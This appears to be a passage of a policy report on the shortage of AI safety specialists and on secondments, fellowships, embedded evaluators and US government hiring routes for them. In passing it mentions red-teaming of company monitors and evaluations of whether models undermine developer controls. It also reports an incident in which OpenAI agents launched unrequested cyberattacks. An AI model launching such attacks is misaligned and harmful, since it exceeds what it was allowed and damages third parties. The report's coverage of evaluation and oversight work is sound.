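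The evidence on research quality is mixed. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people produced more of the most highly cited AI papers after moving to the big firms. Jurowetzki and colleagues found a rise in citations that faded over time, and the 2025 study found that the work became less novel.

Departures also affect the students who remain. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, used LinkedIn to identify 211 AI professors at North American universities who took a company job or founded a start-up between 2004 and 2018. One left in 2004 and 40 left in 2018, and 70 of the 211 also kept a university post. They then tested whether universities that lost more professors later produced fewer AI start-up founders, controlling for the year and for lasting differences between universities.

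A one-standard-deviation increase in the loss of tenured professors four to six years before a class graduated was associated with nearly 5 per cent fewer AI founders in that class and 20 per cent less early funding for their start-ups. Losses in the three years before graduation had no clear effect, presumably because those students had already had time to learn from the professors. Other kinds of IT start-up showed no such decline, so a general decline at the university is an unlikely explanation. Founding a company is very different from doing safety research, but both draw on advanced knowledge that somebody has to teach. If safety research works the same way, losing a good teacher would affect the field only some years later.

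Not everyone accepts that there has been an exodus. An older CSET study, reported by Inside Higher Ed, found that AI experts still wanted academic careers, and that universities were short of AI professors because they had not hired fast enough to keep up with student numbers. Gofman and Jin's figures partly support this, because only 211 (about 5 per cent) of the 4,086 academics whose profiles they examined had left. But those who left were influential. The professors who left in 2018 accounted for almost 19 per cent of all citations to AI professors at their universities.

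The market has changed since these studies. Akcigit and colleagues' earnings figures stop in 2021, and the six big firms Miserocchi and colleagues studied do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The pull on safety researchers today could well be stronger than anything these studies measured.

### Paying for the freedom to publish

Some researchers turn the companies down, partly because they want to decide for themselves what to publish. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, estimated how much salary scientists give up for that freedom. Stern surveyed 66 biologists who had 166 job offers between them, and compared the offers that each person had received. Jobs that allowed publication paid about 25 per cent less than jobs that did not. The discount disappeared when Stern compared salaries across different people, because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and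 more freedom.

The result is suggestive but fragile. More than nine in ten of the offers allowed publication, so the estimate depends on the few that did not. When Stern left out academic jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant.

Scientists also differ widely in how much they care about publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, used data on more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Some were unwilling to give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given it up for no extra pay. If AI researchers are similar, companies will attract many of those who mind secrecy least, and universities and non-profits will keep more of those who mind it most. A higher salary alone may not persuade the second group to join a company.

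Even Stern's full 25 per cent would not explain the choices people make in London, where someone who takes UK AISI's highest salary instead of Anthropic's lowest gives up 44 per cent, before counting shares. People who do this must value something else about the job, such as independence or a say in public policy. The choice between publishing and not publishing is also less stark in AI safety than it was for Stern's biologists. Anthropic's advertisement lists writing research papers and blog posts among the job's typical projects, although the company can still withhold results.

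### The argument over working inside the companies

Safety researchers disagree about whether their colleagues should take jobs at AI companies. People in favour argue that the companies will train and release their models whether or not outsiders approve, so it is better for them to have careful people on staff. Anthropic's alignment researchers assess models before release and test the company's safeguards by training models to defeat them. Employees also have to install any better safeguard that an outsider invents. When METR's researcher got past Anthropic's monitors in early 2026, only Anthropic's staff could repair them.

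Critics reply that working at an AI company does not guarantee influence over its decisions. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new safety team called Superalignment. Within a year both of its leaders had left and the company had dissolved the team. A junior recruit can hardly expect more influence than those leaders had. A company can also point to its safety team when regulators or customers ask about risk, even if managers ignore the team's advice. The researchers own shares that gain value when the company does well, and confidentiality terms may limit what they can say after they leave.

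One argument for joining an AI company is that boycotts make things worse. If careful people refuse to work there, the company will go on building models with fewer of them, and the next one to join would matter more. This argument is reasonable for someone who would have real authority over a release or a safety system, but poor for a junior recruit to a team that managers already overrule.

The critics have a stronger case when they say that the companies hire staff away from the bodies that check them. METR has the money to pay more researchers but cannot find enough suitable ones, and the studies of academics suggest that those who leave publish less and that their universities lose their teaching. Supporters can fairly reply that a safer model benefits everyone, whoever pays the people who made it safer. But fewer outsiders are then able to check how safe the model is, so the public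 has to rely on the company's own account.

Where specialists are most useful depends on the kind of work they do. An engineer who can build safety measures into a live product is probably most useful inside a company, since that work does not exist anywhere else. Someone who judges whether a company's models are safe enough to release is usually more useful outside, because people have good reason to discount the judgement of an employee with shares. Outside evaluators need access, and UK AISI has shown that a public body can negotiate for it. But the companies can also withdraw that access, which seriously weakens the case for staying outside.

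Working outside AI companies does not guarantee independence from them. Akcigit and colleagues found that a growing share of AI academics' income comes from second jobs, and their data leave out most consulting fees, so the true share is higher. A professor who hopes to spend next year at an AI company may also hesitate to criticise it.

### Visas and distance

Some specialists could not move even for the right pay, because many work visas tie the holder to one employer. In the United States, someone on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, can work only for an employer that has petitioned for them. Universities are exempt from the yearly limit on these visas and most companies are not, so a researcher moving from a university to a company may first have to get a place under the limit. Secondments can also be difficult, because sending an H-1B holder to work in another city usually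 means amending the petition. In Britain, a person on a Skilled Worker visa generally has to make a new application before changing employers.

Immigration rules affect a growing part of the workforce. Akcigit and colleagues found that the US-born share of AI researchers in American industry had fallen by 5.5 percentage points since 2001, almost entirely because more researchers were coming from China and India. People born in those two countries face the longest waits for employer-sponsored permanent residence, and changing jobs can mean repeating part of the application. Even a rich company like Anthropic, which employs an immigration lawyer and sponsors visas, warns applicants that it cannot do so for every role and every candidate.

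Distance is the other obstacle. METR wanted its senior software engineer to work in person in Berkeley, and Anthropic prefers its alignment researchers to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. At the start of 2026, it told applicants for the same job in London that it was prioritising San Francisco and that they would have to travel there occasionally. UK AISI's 2025 advertisement required a security clearance, for which applicants needed to have lived in the UK for at least two years.

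A researcher could go from Anthropic to METR without moving house, whereas going from Anthropic's San Francisco office to UK AISI could require a new visa, a new home, a new school for the children and a security clearance that a newcomer to Britain cannot get. Secondments within the Bay Area or within London avoid most of these obstacles, although a visa can still delay a move within the same city.

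## Deciding whether to lend a specialist, and in what form

Lending a specialist adds nobody to the field, because the host organisation gains the same person the home organisation loses. Whether AI safety benefits depends on how much more useful the specialist is at the host than at home, and on how much of their time the move uses up.

### Counting the months

A simple sum covers most of this:

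net gain = (m − s) × host value − (m − b) × home value + k

Here m is the number of months the person is away, and s is the number of those months they spend settling in. Backfill, b, is the number of months of temporary cover for the work they leave behind. Host value and home value are what a month of the person's work is worth to AI safety in each place. The last term, k, is the value of whatever the person brings back, such as knowledge of how the host tests its models. Value is easiest to measure in months of the person's ordinary work at home, which makes the home value 1.

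A specialist who is lent for a year and takes two months to settle in gives the host ten months of useful work. If the home organisation finds four months of backfill, it loses eight months of work. Assuming the person brings nothing back, the loan then breaks even at a host value of 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8, so it can be worthwhile even if the person is a little less useful at the host than at home. Without backfill, the home organisation loses all twelve months, and the host value has to be at least 12 ÷ 10, or 1.2.

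Backfill helps only if it comes from outside the pool of scarce people. If the home organisation covers the four months by borrowing a senior researcher from another safety team, that team loses four months instead, and the host value must again be about 1.2. The replacement's output matters too, so someone who gets half as much done as the specialist would over eight months provides four months of backfill. A university can usually pay somebody to teach a course for a term, but few organisations could find temporary cover for a senior researcher who supervises a team of juniors.

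| Loan | Months away | Settling in | Backfill | Value brought back (k) | Host value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, with cover | 12 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| One year, no cover | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Three months, no cover | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Six months, no cover | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Two years, no cover | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| One year, no cover, useful knowledge brought back | 12 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 |

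Settling in takes about as long for a short loan as for a long one, so it uses up a larger share of a short loan. A loan of a few weeks makes sense only for someone who can start work within days on a narrow task they already know how to do. The knowledge a specialist brings back (k) can make up for having no replacement while they are away, but it is the hardest term to estimate, and most of the evidence on it comes from academics lent to the National Science Foundation.

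The best loans come from organisations where a specialist is temporarily underused. In 2025, for example, some larger organisations had supervisors waiting for new junior posts. If a month of such a supervisor's time is worth half its usual value to the home organisation, a year's loan without backfill breaks even at a host value of 0.6. A small non-profit with three newcomers and nobody to guide them would probably get far more than that from the loan. But the newcomers lose their supervisor when the loan ends, so the host should decide at the start who will take over.

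### Who gains and who loses

The sum counts gains and losses across the whole field, but a home organisation is responsible for its own work. In the example with four months of backfill, suppose a month of the person's work is worth the same in both places. The host gains ten months of work and the home organisation loses eight, so the home organisation's director could reasonably refuse even though the field gains two months overall. The host can offer to pay the salary, as SEMATECH did for its assignees, but this makes up for the loss only if the home organisation can use the money to hire a replacement. METR had the money to hire researchers and still struggled to find them.

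The person may also decide not to come back. If there is a one in five chance of this and the home organisation would need nine months to find a successor, its expected loss grows by 1.8 months of work. The field loses less, since the person would still be doing safety research at the host, but the home organisation decides whether to lend and will count the full 1.8 months.

Nobody can measure precisely how much a loan is worth to the host, and a host that wants to borrow someone tends to overstate it. Asking which project the host would delay without the person, and for how long, is more informative than asking how badly it needs help. A funder should also find out who would do the work otherwise. If the host could hire somebody nearly as good within two months, the loan is worth only what the specialist would add beyond that hire. Willingness to pay is a poor guide, because a rich AI company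 can easily outbid a small non-profit for work that matters less.

### Academics on leave at companies

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022. He wrote in *OpenAI!*, a blog post from that June, that he would take a year's leave to think about the theoretical foundations of AI safety, working mostly from home in Texas with occasional trips to San Francisco. He would keep 30 per cent of his time for running the university's Quantum Information Center and working with his students and postdocs. After the year, he would return to full-time teaching and research.

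The trade-off is unusually favourable here because Aaronson's field was quantum computing. AI safety lost nothing by his absence from Texas and gained a new theorist. A loan from a neighbouring discipline can therefore enlarge the field, which a loan between two safety teams cannot do. The loss fell on quantum computing. When a student who had been looking forward to Aaronson's course on quantum information asked whether he would still teach it that year, he apologised that he would not and suggested taking it a year later. He added that the students who were counting on the course had given him more pause than anything else about the move.

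The leave lasted two years. In May 2024, as it neared its end, Aaronson described his work in *Openness on OpenAI*. He had worked on watermarking, which marks ChatGPT's output so that others can tell where it came from. It was not among the three research topics he had thought most likely when he started. After a long delay, interest in watermarking had grown inside the company and among legislators, and he planned to spend his last months there helping to get it into use. By then OpenAI was breaking up his team, Superalignment.

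At the start, Aaronson considered whether OpenAI wanted his name more than his work, and admitted that he could not prove otherwise. Two years later he was sure that the staff he had met were serious about safety, but he accepted that good intentions might not survive bad incentives. Anyone arranging a loan faces a similar practical risk. A host can welcome a specialist and take the work seriously but still not use it in a product, which makes the loan worth much less than both sides expected.

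The ideas he brought back to Texas look more promising. He had found several problems in theoretical computer science that arise from AI safety, including a class of problems that matters for both interpretability and experiments with quantum computers. He planned to move part of his academic work in that direction, recruit students who wanted to work on such problems and apply for grants. If he did, one leave of absence would have led a university group to start training people in AI safety. But he wrote this before he went back, so it is evidence only of what he intended.

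A university that grants such a leave should plan for it to last longer than the professor first proposes. Aaronson's leave doubled in length, and Austan Goolsbee was in his third year away from Chicago when he returned from the White House. A second year lowers the value the host must gain for the loan to break even, because the person has already settled in, but it also doubles the teaching that others must cover. The university at least keeps a claim to the person. When the Superalignment team broke up, Aaronson still had his job in Texas, whereas someone who had resigned to join the team would have had no such job to return to.

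### Splitting one person's time, or the cost of a post

For at least his first year, Aaronson's arrangement was close to a joint appointment, with about 70 per cent of his time going to OpenAI and 30 per cent to the university. Joint appointments suit long relationships better than urgent gaps, because settling in takes up a larger share of a short appointment. A researcher who spends half of each week at a host for a year gives it six months of work. If settling in takes two of those months, four are left, and the host value has to reach 1.5, just as it would for a six-month full-time loan. Over three years the host gets eighteen months of work and still loses only two to settling in, so the required host value falls to about 1.1.

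Part-time loans also let specialists share what they learn with their home organisation every week, rather than only when they return. The home organisation hears about new ways of testing models sooner, and the specialist stays in touch with colleagues there. The usual drawback is that the specialist has two sets of meetings and two managers who each expect more than half a week of work.

The neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton split his time between Google and the University of Toronto for about ten years, then resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. The arrangement evidently suited both employers while he was doing ordinary research. A safety researcher is likely to want to criticise one of the two employers much sooner.

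A university chair can be a co-funded post. In 2019 the University of Cambridge appointed Neil Lawrence, who had been directing machine learning research at Amazon's office in the city, as its first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning. DeepMind funded the chair and the university employed the professor. The chair is not a safety post, but a donor could fund one in AI safety in the same way. The holder of a permanent chair can supervise doctoral students for decades, whereas a loan can end just as the students become useful. The university still has to fill the chair, however, and if it hires from another safety organisation, it moves a scarce specialist within the field instead of adding one.

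Doctoral students can be co-funded too. Under France's CIFRE scheme, a company employs a student, normally for three years, while a university laboratory supervises the thesis and the state subsidises the company's costs. A similar scheme for AI safety could give students access to a company's live systems and a professor's guidance, and they would learn how engineers build safety measures into products. It would take at least three years to produce its first graduates. In the meantime it would not ease the shortage of supervisors, because each student would need one at the university and probably another at the company.

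### Visitors, joint projects and company fellowships

Some exchanges don't require anyone to leave their job. UK AISI's *Academic Engagement* programme pairs its technical staff with university researchers on projects that usually last four to six months. Early projects included work with Sergey Levine at Berkeley on making models less deceptive and with Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. The two sides refine the question together and publish the results as papers, code or datasets. The institute sometimes contributes money or computing power.

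In a joint project, the professor keeps teaching and the institute's staff stay where they are, so neither employer loses much. The gain is probably also smaller than from a secondment, because two people who discuss one experiment every week learn a lot about that experiment but much less about how the other organisation makes decisions. If the two sides only want to do a piece of research together, they have no reason to arrange a secondment.

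Visiting researcher programmes bring people together in person, and in AI safety they can be very short. Meridian and Cambridge AI Safety Hub invited applications for a one-week programme in Cambridge in April 2025, with room for about 30 people. The organisers paid for travel, accommodation and meals. Visitors were to spend two days meeting possible collaborators, form teams on the third day, and finish a grant proposal by the seventh for a $40 million funding round at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Anyone who won a grant could return to Cambridge and work from Meridian's offices, with help from a research manager.

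Someone from MATS doubted that this would help most graduates of programmes like theirs. On average, 81 per cent of MATS alumni who applied for its follow-on programme already obtained outside grants or equivalent contract work, and writing a proposal was not their main worry. The organisers answered that the grant was only part of the purpose. They also wanted researchers to meet people they would otherwise never have worked with, and hoped to offer stable, funded visiting posts later. Both sides have a point. A week is long enough to find a collaborator but much too short to learn how another organisation works, so an employer loses very little by letting a specialist attend and can expect little in return unless the collaboration continues.

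Company fellowships last longer but give little more access. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers and engineers, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get an OpenAI mentor, a monthly stipend and computing support, and can work remotely or from Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley. OpenAI expects them to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They receive credits to use OpenAI's models but have no access to its internal systems.

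This restriction makes the fellowship a poor substitute for a secondment. A fellow can learn from a mentor how to choose a research question, but will not see how OpenAI monitors its own agents or decides whether a model is ready for release. An experienced evaluator who took five months off to be a fellow would leave their employer short-staffed and learn little that they could not have learned from outside OpenAI. A good security engineer who has never worked on AI might benefit much more from the same five months. The fellowship also takes up the time of mentors, who could presumably otherwise supervise OpenAI's own junior staff.

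### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded placements, such as METR's three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026, give outsiders the closest view of a company's systems. That autumn, METR and Redwood Research each supplied one person for a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. This is a useful model for small organisations because neither non-profit had to staff the team alone.

The home organisation hardly loses the person, since a METR researcher working in Anthropic's office is still doing METR's work, with better information. This is the main reason such placements can be very short. The evaluator already knows the task and only has to learn where things are.

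Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how models were trained and how the finished ones behaved. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because bank supervisors have the authority of the state and can order changes, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. In November, Amodei partly addressed this difference by including embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

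Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside testing alone is not enough. Until recently, evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the company's own staff may have been using it for months, and some of the worst risks arise during that period. Outsiders with access only to the model also cannot tell whether the company's monitors cover every place where it is running. Apollo's example is an incident earlier in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched unrequested cyberattacks involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The behaviour arose well before outsiders would have tested the finished model. Apollo does this kind of evaluation and stands to gain from more of it, but the argument about timing holds regardless.

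Anthropic had started using independent evaluators by mid-October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access, and that SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture were also acting as evaluators. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team has six people, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

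OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments differ a good deal:

| Group | Agreed staff and time | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice |
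| Transluce | Staff on site for six weeks | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests pick up deception and manipulation |
| METR | Two assessments | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then test its monitoring again |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers | Study the inside of models during training, chiefly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes access, within agreed limits, to OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower review of the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training. Transluce's six-week assessment could not have ended before late December 2026, and Apollo's pilot runs into 2027, so it is too early to judge what either has found.

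Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators the same level of access as employees. The four groups get only the access their assignments require. This criticism seems fair, but starting with a limited assignment lets a small evaluator send people for six weeks without committing them for a year. Mowshowitz also thought that Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work. It is the closest of the four to a secondment, because its findings mainly serve the host.

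Evaluators are scarce too, and permanent teams would need a lot of them. METR's six people at Anthropic would be roughly one in six of its 35 or so staff. Putting six people into each of the four companies whose internal models METR studied early in the year would take 24, more than two-thirds of its staff. Apollo's pilot takes up two years of one person's working time. Companies that want evaluators in their offices will have to draw on several organisations, as Anthropic and OpenAI have started to do, and a law requiring embedded teams would need to allow time to train more evaluators.

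### Why so few schemes lend in both directions

All these arrangements either bring outsiders into companies or let people collaborate from where they are. Formal two-way schemes, in which a company lends engineers to a non-profit or university and borrows researchers in return, seem to be very rare in AI safety. None is well known. That is weak evidence, because two organisations can agree on a loan without announcing it, but a standing scheme would need to advertise for people and would be hard to miss.

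Conflicts of interest are probably the main obstacle to loans from companies to evaluators. Anthropic itself thinks an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. An Anthropic engineer on loan to METR would normally do both. METR could ask the engineer to work on other companies' models instead, but OpenAI would probably not want a rival's employee to see its unreleased models. That would leave the engineer with general research on methods, which may still be useful but is not the work METR needs more people to do.

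Secrecy and competition law also make companies reluctant to lend specialists to one another. Rival chip makers did lend engineers to SEMATECH, but it was a shared organisation working on problems common to the whole industry. AI companies might lend staff on similar terms to a shared laboratory for testing methods, but much less readily to each other.

For non-profits, small size is likely to matter more than secrecy. Technical safety organisations averaged about nine staff in the September 2025 count. An organisation of that size would lose a ninth of its staff by lending one person, and probably someone whose work nobody else there can do. An employer may also feel that arranging a year's trial at an AI company helps the company recruit its staff. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher in Berkeley who wants to work at an AI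 company is free to take a job at one.

None of this explains why companies do not regularly lend safety researchers to universities. A researcher who taught and supervised students for a year would have few conflicts of interest and would not need to reveal secrets. The students would get an experienced supervisor, and the company would meet good people before its competitors did. The most likely obstacles are that the company values the researcher's time very highly and that no one has offered to organise the exchange. A funder who wanted to try a two-way scheme could start with this kind of loan, involving two or three companies and a university near their offices.

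### Choosing a form

The right form of loan depends on what the receiving organisation lacks. If organisers decide to run secondments and only then look for people to second, they are likely to move specialists who were more useful where they were.

| What is missing | Form that fits | Sensible length | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised practice for people new to the field | Fellowship | Four to six months | Mentors have too little time, and no job follows |
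| An experienced person to run a team now | Secondment from an employer with time to spare | A year or more | The team has no successor when the loan ends |
| Expertise from a neighbouring academic field | Leave of absence | One to two years | The leave overruns, and the host does not use the work |
| Regular contact between two organisations | Joint appointment | Three years or more | Both employers expect more than their share |
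| Lasting capacity to teach and supervise | Co-funded chair | Permanent | The new professor leaves a gap elsewhere |
| People trained in both research and live systems | Co-funded doctoral post | Three to four years | Supervisors are already full |
| An outside check on a company's internal systems | Embedded placement | Weeks for a single test, months for a training run | The company limits access, or the evaluator runs out of staff |
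| Up-to-date knowledge in an office that cannot keep specialists | Rotation | One to two years for each person | Somebody is always settling in |
| Help with one research question | Joint project | Four to six months | Neither side learns much about how the other works |

If two forms would both meet the need, the better first choice is the one that takes less of the specialist's time away from their home organisation. A university and a company that have never worked together could begin with a joint project of a few months. If the work keeps stalling because the professor cannot see the company's systems, an embedded placement would solve that problem. A year's secondment is justified when the host needs the specialist's daily judgement on problems that keep changing and the home organisation has arranged adequate cover for their work.

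## Placing specialists in government

Government institutes that test AI models have good reason to borrow specialists for a year or more, because the problems they work on change with every new model and few institutes can match company pay. In the United States, hiring law largely determines what form these placements can take, and company employees are not eligible for the form closest to a secondment.

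*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), from the think tank LawAI (Institute for Law & AI), compares how quickly the main US routes could bring outside experts into federal agencies during an emergency, such as the theft of a frontier model. It found that even the quicker routes routinely take three to six months.

### Borrowing from universities and non-profits

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a non-profit, a federally funded research centre, or a state, local or tribal government. The agency signs an agreement with the home organisation, which continues to employ the person. The agreement can last up to two years, and the two sides can extend it once, by up to two more. After four years in a row, the person must return to the home organisation for at least twelve months. Either side can end the loan early, and it ends automatically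 if the person stops working for the home organisation.

Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) in 1970 mainly to move expertise from the federal government to the states. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes how federal staff helped states run federally funded programmes. Between 1984 and 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency sent 205 people to state and local governments and took in only 26. Today most assignments bring people into federal agencies. The National Science Foundation is the best-studied user, and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, borrowed specialists make up about half of the staff. The White House science office approved 32 IPA assignments in the first nineteen months of the Biden administration.

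LawAI expects METR and Redwood Research to be eligible to lend staff to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). Companies are not eligible, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, which have a social purpose in their charters but can still make a profit. Independent researchers cannot use the IPA either, because they have no home organisation to sign the agreement. The person must also have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days, so a company engineer cannot qualify by joining a non-profit for a week.

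The agency and the home organisation can split the cost however they like, with the agency paying all, part or none of the salary. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advises them to share the cost according to who benefits, but it accepts exceptions when one side is short of money. A foundation can also pay the home organisation to cover the salary.

This flexibility lets specialists work in government without accepting its lower pay. A researcher earning $285,548, METR's lowest advertised salary in 2026, could keep that salary while working at an agency that can pay an outside expert only about $163,000 in base salary. Someone still has to cover the difference, and the home organisation may be reluctant to pay a person who is working for someone else.

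People on IPA assignments can lead projects, assign work and set deadlines, but they cannot formally supervise federal employees, for example by writing their annual appraisals. This limits how far the IPA can help with the shortage of research supervisors. A borrowed scientist could tell junior staff which experiments are worth running, but the agency would still need a permanent official with time to manage those staff.

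An organisation's first loan of a specialist to government is usually its slowest. An agency has to certify that a non-profit is eligible, and does so only once there is a particular person to borrow. Lawyers on both sides then work through the agreement. The certification is permanent and other agencies can rely on it, so a second loan should be quicker. A foundation could speed up later loans by helping several safety organisations through their first agreements, even if each lent only one person part-time.

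Universities may also be unwilling to release staff. One expert told LawAI that academics can have trouble persuading their institutions to grant leave for an IPA assignment even in ordinary times with plenty of notice. In an emergency, the home organisation might want its specialist back when the agency needed them most, and it would have the right to end the assignment.

### Hiring people from companies

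An agency that wants somebody from a company generally has to hire them or sign a contract. The simplest way to hire is to appoint the person as an expert or consultant, which most agencies can do whoever the person works for. A full-time appointment lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it once. Someone who works only when needed, with no fixed schedule, can stay indefinitely. Experts may also waive their government pay and keep their company salary, which makes this route almost free for the agency.

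However, an expert is not allowed to do work that the agency's regular employees do, or to fill in when the agency is short of staff. CAISI's regular employees test AI models, so an engineer appointed to test more of them could break the rule, while one who designed a kind of test that nobody there knew how to build probably would not. Agencies have to check each appointment for this, which can use up much of the time the route is supposed to save.

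Schedule A is a set of exceptions to the normal competitive hiring process. One covers a "critical hiring need" for 30 days, which can be extended by another 30. Another lets agencies employ university teachers for up to 130 working days a year. A third covers fellowships and exchanges with industry for up to four years. Schedule A employees receive ordinary federal pay and cannot waive it. The main advantage of Schedule A is that OPM can add an exception without going to Congress, so it could create one for AI specialists fairly quickly.

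| Route | Who is eligible | Maximum length | Who pays | Time to arrange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA assignment | Staff of universities, non-profits, federal research centres and state, local or tribal governments | Two years, plus a two-year extension | Agency, home organisation or both | Usually three to six months, sometimes a year |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone | Two years full-time; no limit for occasional work | Agency, up to about $163,000 base pay, unless the expert waives it | Can be quick, but internal checks cause delays |
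| Schedule A, critical need | Anyone | 60 days in a year | Agency | Possibly days or weeks |
| Schedule A, academics | University and college teachers | 130 working days a year | Agency | Weeks or months |
| Schedule A, exchange programme | Depends on the programme | Four years | Agency | Months, if the programme is new |

Agencies can also buy expertise through a contract. Setting up a new contract can take months or years, but an agency that already has a suitable one can usually place an order under it within weeks. Contractors cannot make decisions that belong to officials, and the agency needs its own people to judge the quality of the work, so a contract is of limited use to an office with no AI specialists. Cui and colleagues suggest that an academic on an IPA assignment could help officials assess technical contractors. NASA already lets some of its borrowed staff do this, after checking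 them for conflicts of interest.

### Security clearances and company shares

Some of the most useful work on AI risks involves classified information, such as which groups are trying to build biological weapons. A Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, neighbours and former colleagues. Even someone who already has a clearance can wait weeks or months for a second agency to accept it.

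Six months is a long delay in this field, because the length of task that AI models can complete would roughly triple in that time at the rate METR measured in November 2026. The loan also becomes much harder to justify if the specialist starts before the clearance arrives and has nothing useful to do. If six months of a one-year loan are wasted and there is no backfill, the host would need to value the specialist's work at twice what it is worth at home, or 1.33 times for a two-year loan.

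Agencies can reduce the delay by granting interim clearances, which let people start after a first review of their paperwork. LawAI found that this can save several months, but that some agencies rarely do it and others restrict interim staff so heavily that they can do little. The cheapest solution is to apply early and keep the specialist at their home organisation until the clearance comes through. A non-profit could put two or three people through the process before anyone needed them, if an agency was willing to sponsor them.

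Clearances also exclude many of the people who know most about AI, because only US citizens can get them. In 2022, 59 per cent of AI-related doctorates from American universities went to non-citizens. Past drug use is another obstacle. Some agencies accept almost none, while others overlook use from more than a few years ago, so a candidate can fail at one agency and pass at another.

Citizenship rules also restrict unclassified work. Since the 1940s, Congress has barred most agencies from paying non-citizen employees, with exceptions such as refugees and permanent residents seeking citizenship. Cui and colleagues suggest using the IPA to bring in skilled people living in the US on temporary visas, presumably with the university or non-profit paying them. This could suit a researcher developing general methods for testing models, but it would not help with classified tests.

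Company shares can also create a conflict of interest from the day they are granted, even if they will not vest for years. It is a crime for federal employees and people on IPA assignments to take a substantial part in a matter that directly affects their own finances or those of an outside employer. Someone joining the government for three months is unlikely to sell valuable shares first.

Agencies can relax some of the rules for people who expect to work no more than 130 days in a year by designating them "special government employees". They can draw both a government salary and a company salary for the same day's work. They still may not work on matters that affect their own finances, so an OpenAI engineer with shares in the company probably could not help a government office decide whether OpenAI's latest model was dangerous.

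The rules also bar people who have left government from ever representing anyone else before it in a specific matter they worked on there. MIT's lawyers interpret this cautiously and tell staff that they cannot work on the same matter when they return to the university. A METR researcher who had tested a company's model for the government might similarly have to stay out of METR's dealings with the government about that test. This would hurt a small evaluator, because the researcher would know more about the test than anyone else there.

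### Working at CAISI

CAISI is the obvious federal host for people who test AI models. In December 2025 it invited specialists to register their interest, and said they might join as federal employees, come as guest researchers or work with it through a non-profit. It was looking for software engineers, AI researchers and experts in cybersecurity, biology and measurement. It has offices in Washington and San Francisco, so a researcher from Berkeley could work at the San Francisco office without moving.

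CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has hosted guest researchers in other sciences for decades. NIST's guests are not federal employees, and an outside employer usually keeps paying them. A guest who works on CAISI's questions is effectively on secondment, while one who brings their own project is closer to an embedded placement. CAISI's notice did not specify the length or pay of its guest posts, so a home organisation would have to negotiate both.

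CAISI's leadership has been unstable since then. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story and referred to CAISI by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

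ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that by November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It also called the centre "tiny", and one experienced evaluator could make a large difference to an office of that size. But an academic who spent a year there might come back with nothing to publish, and a non-profit might find that the official it had agreed the work with had left. Before lending anyone, a home organisation should ask who will direct the person's work and whether the results will be made public.

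### US Tech Force

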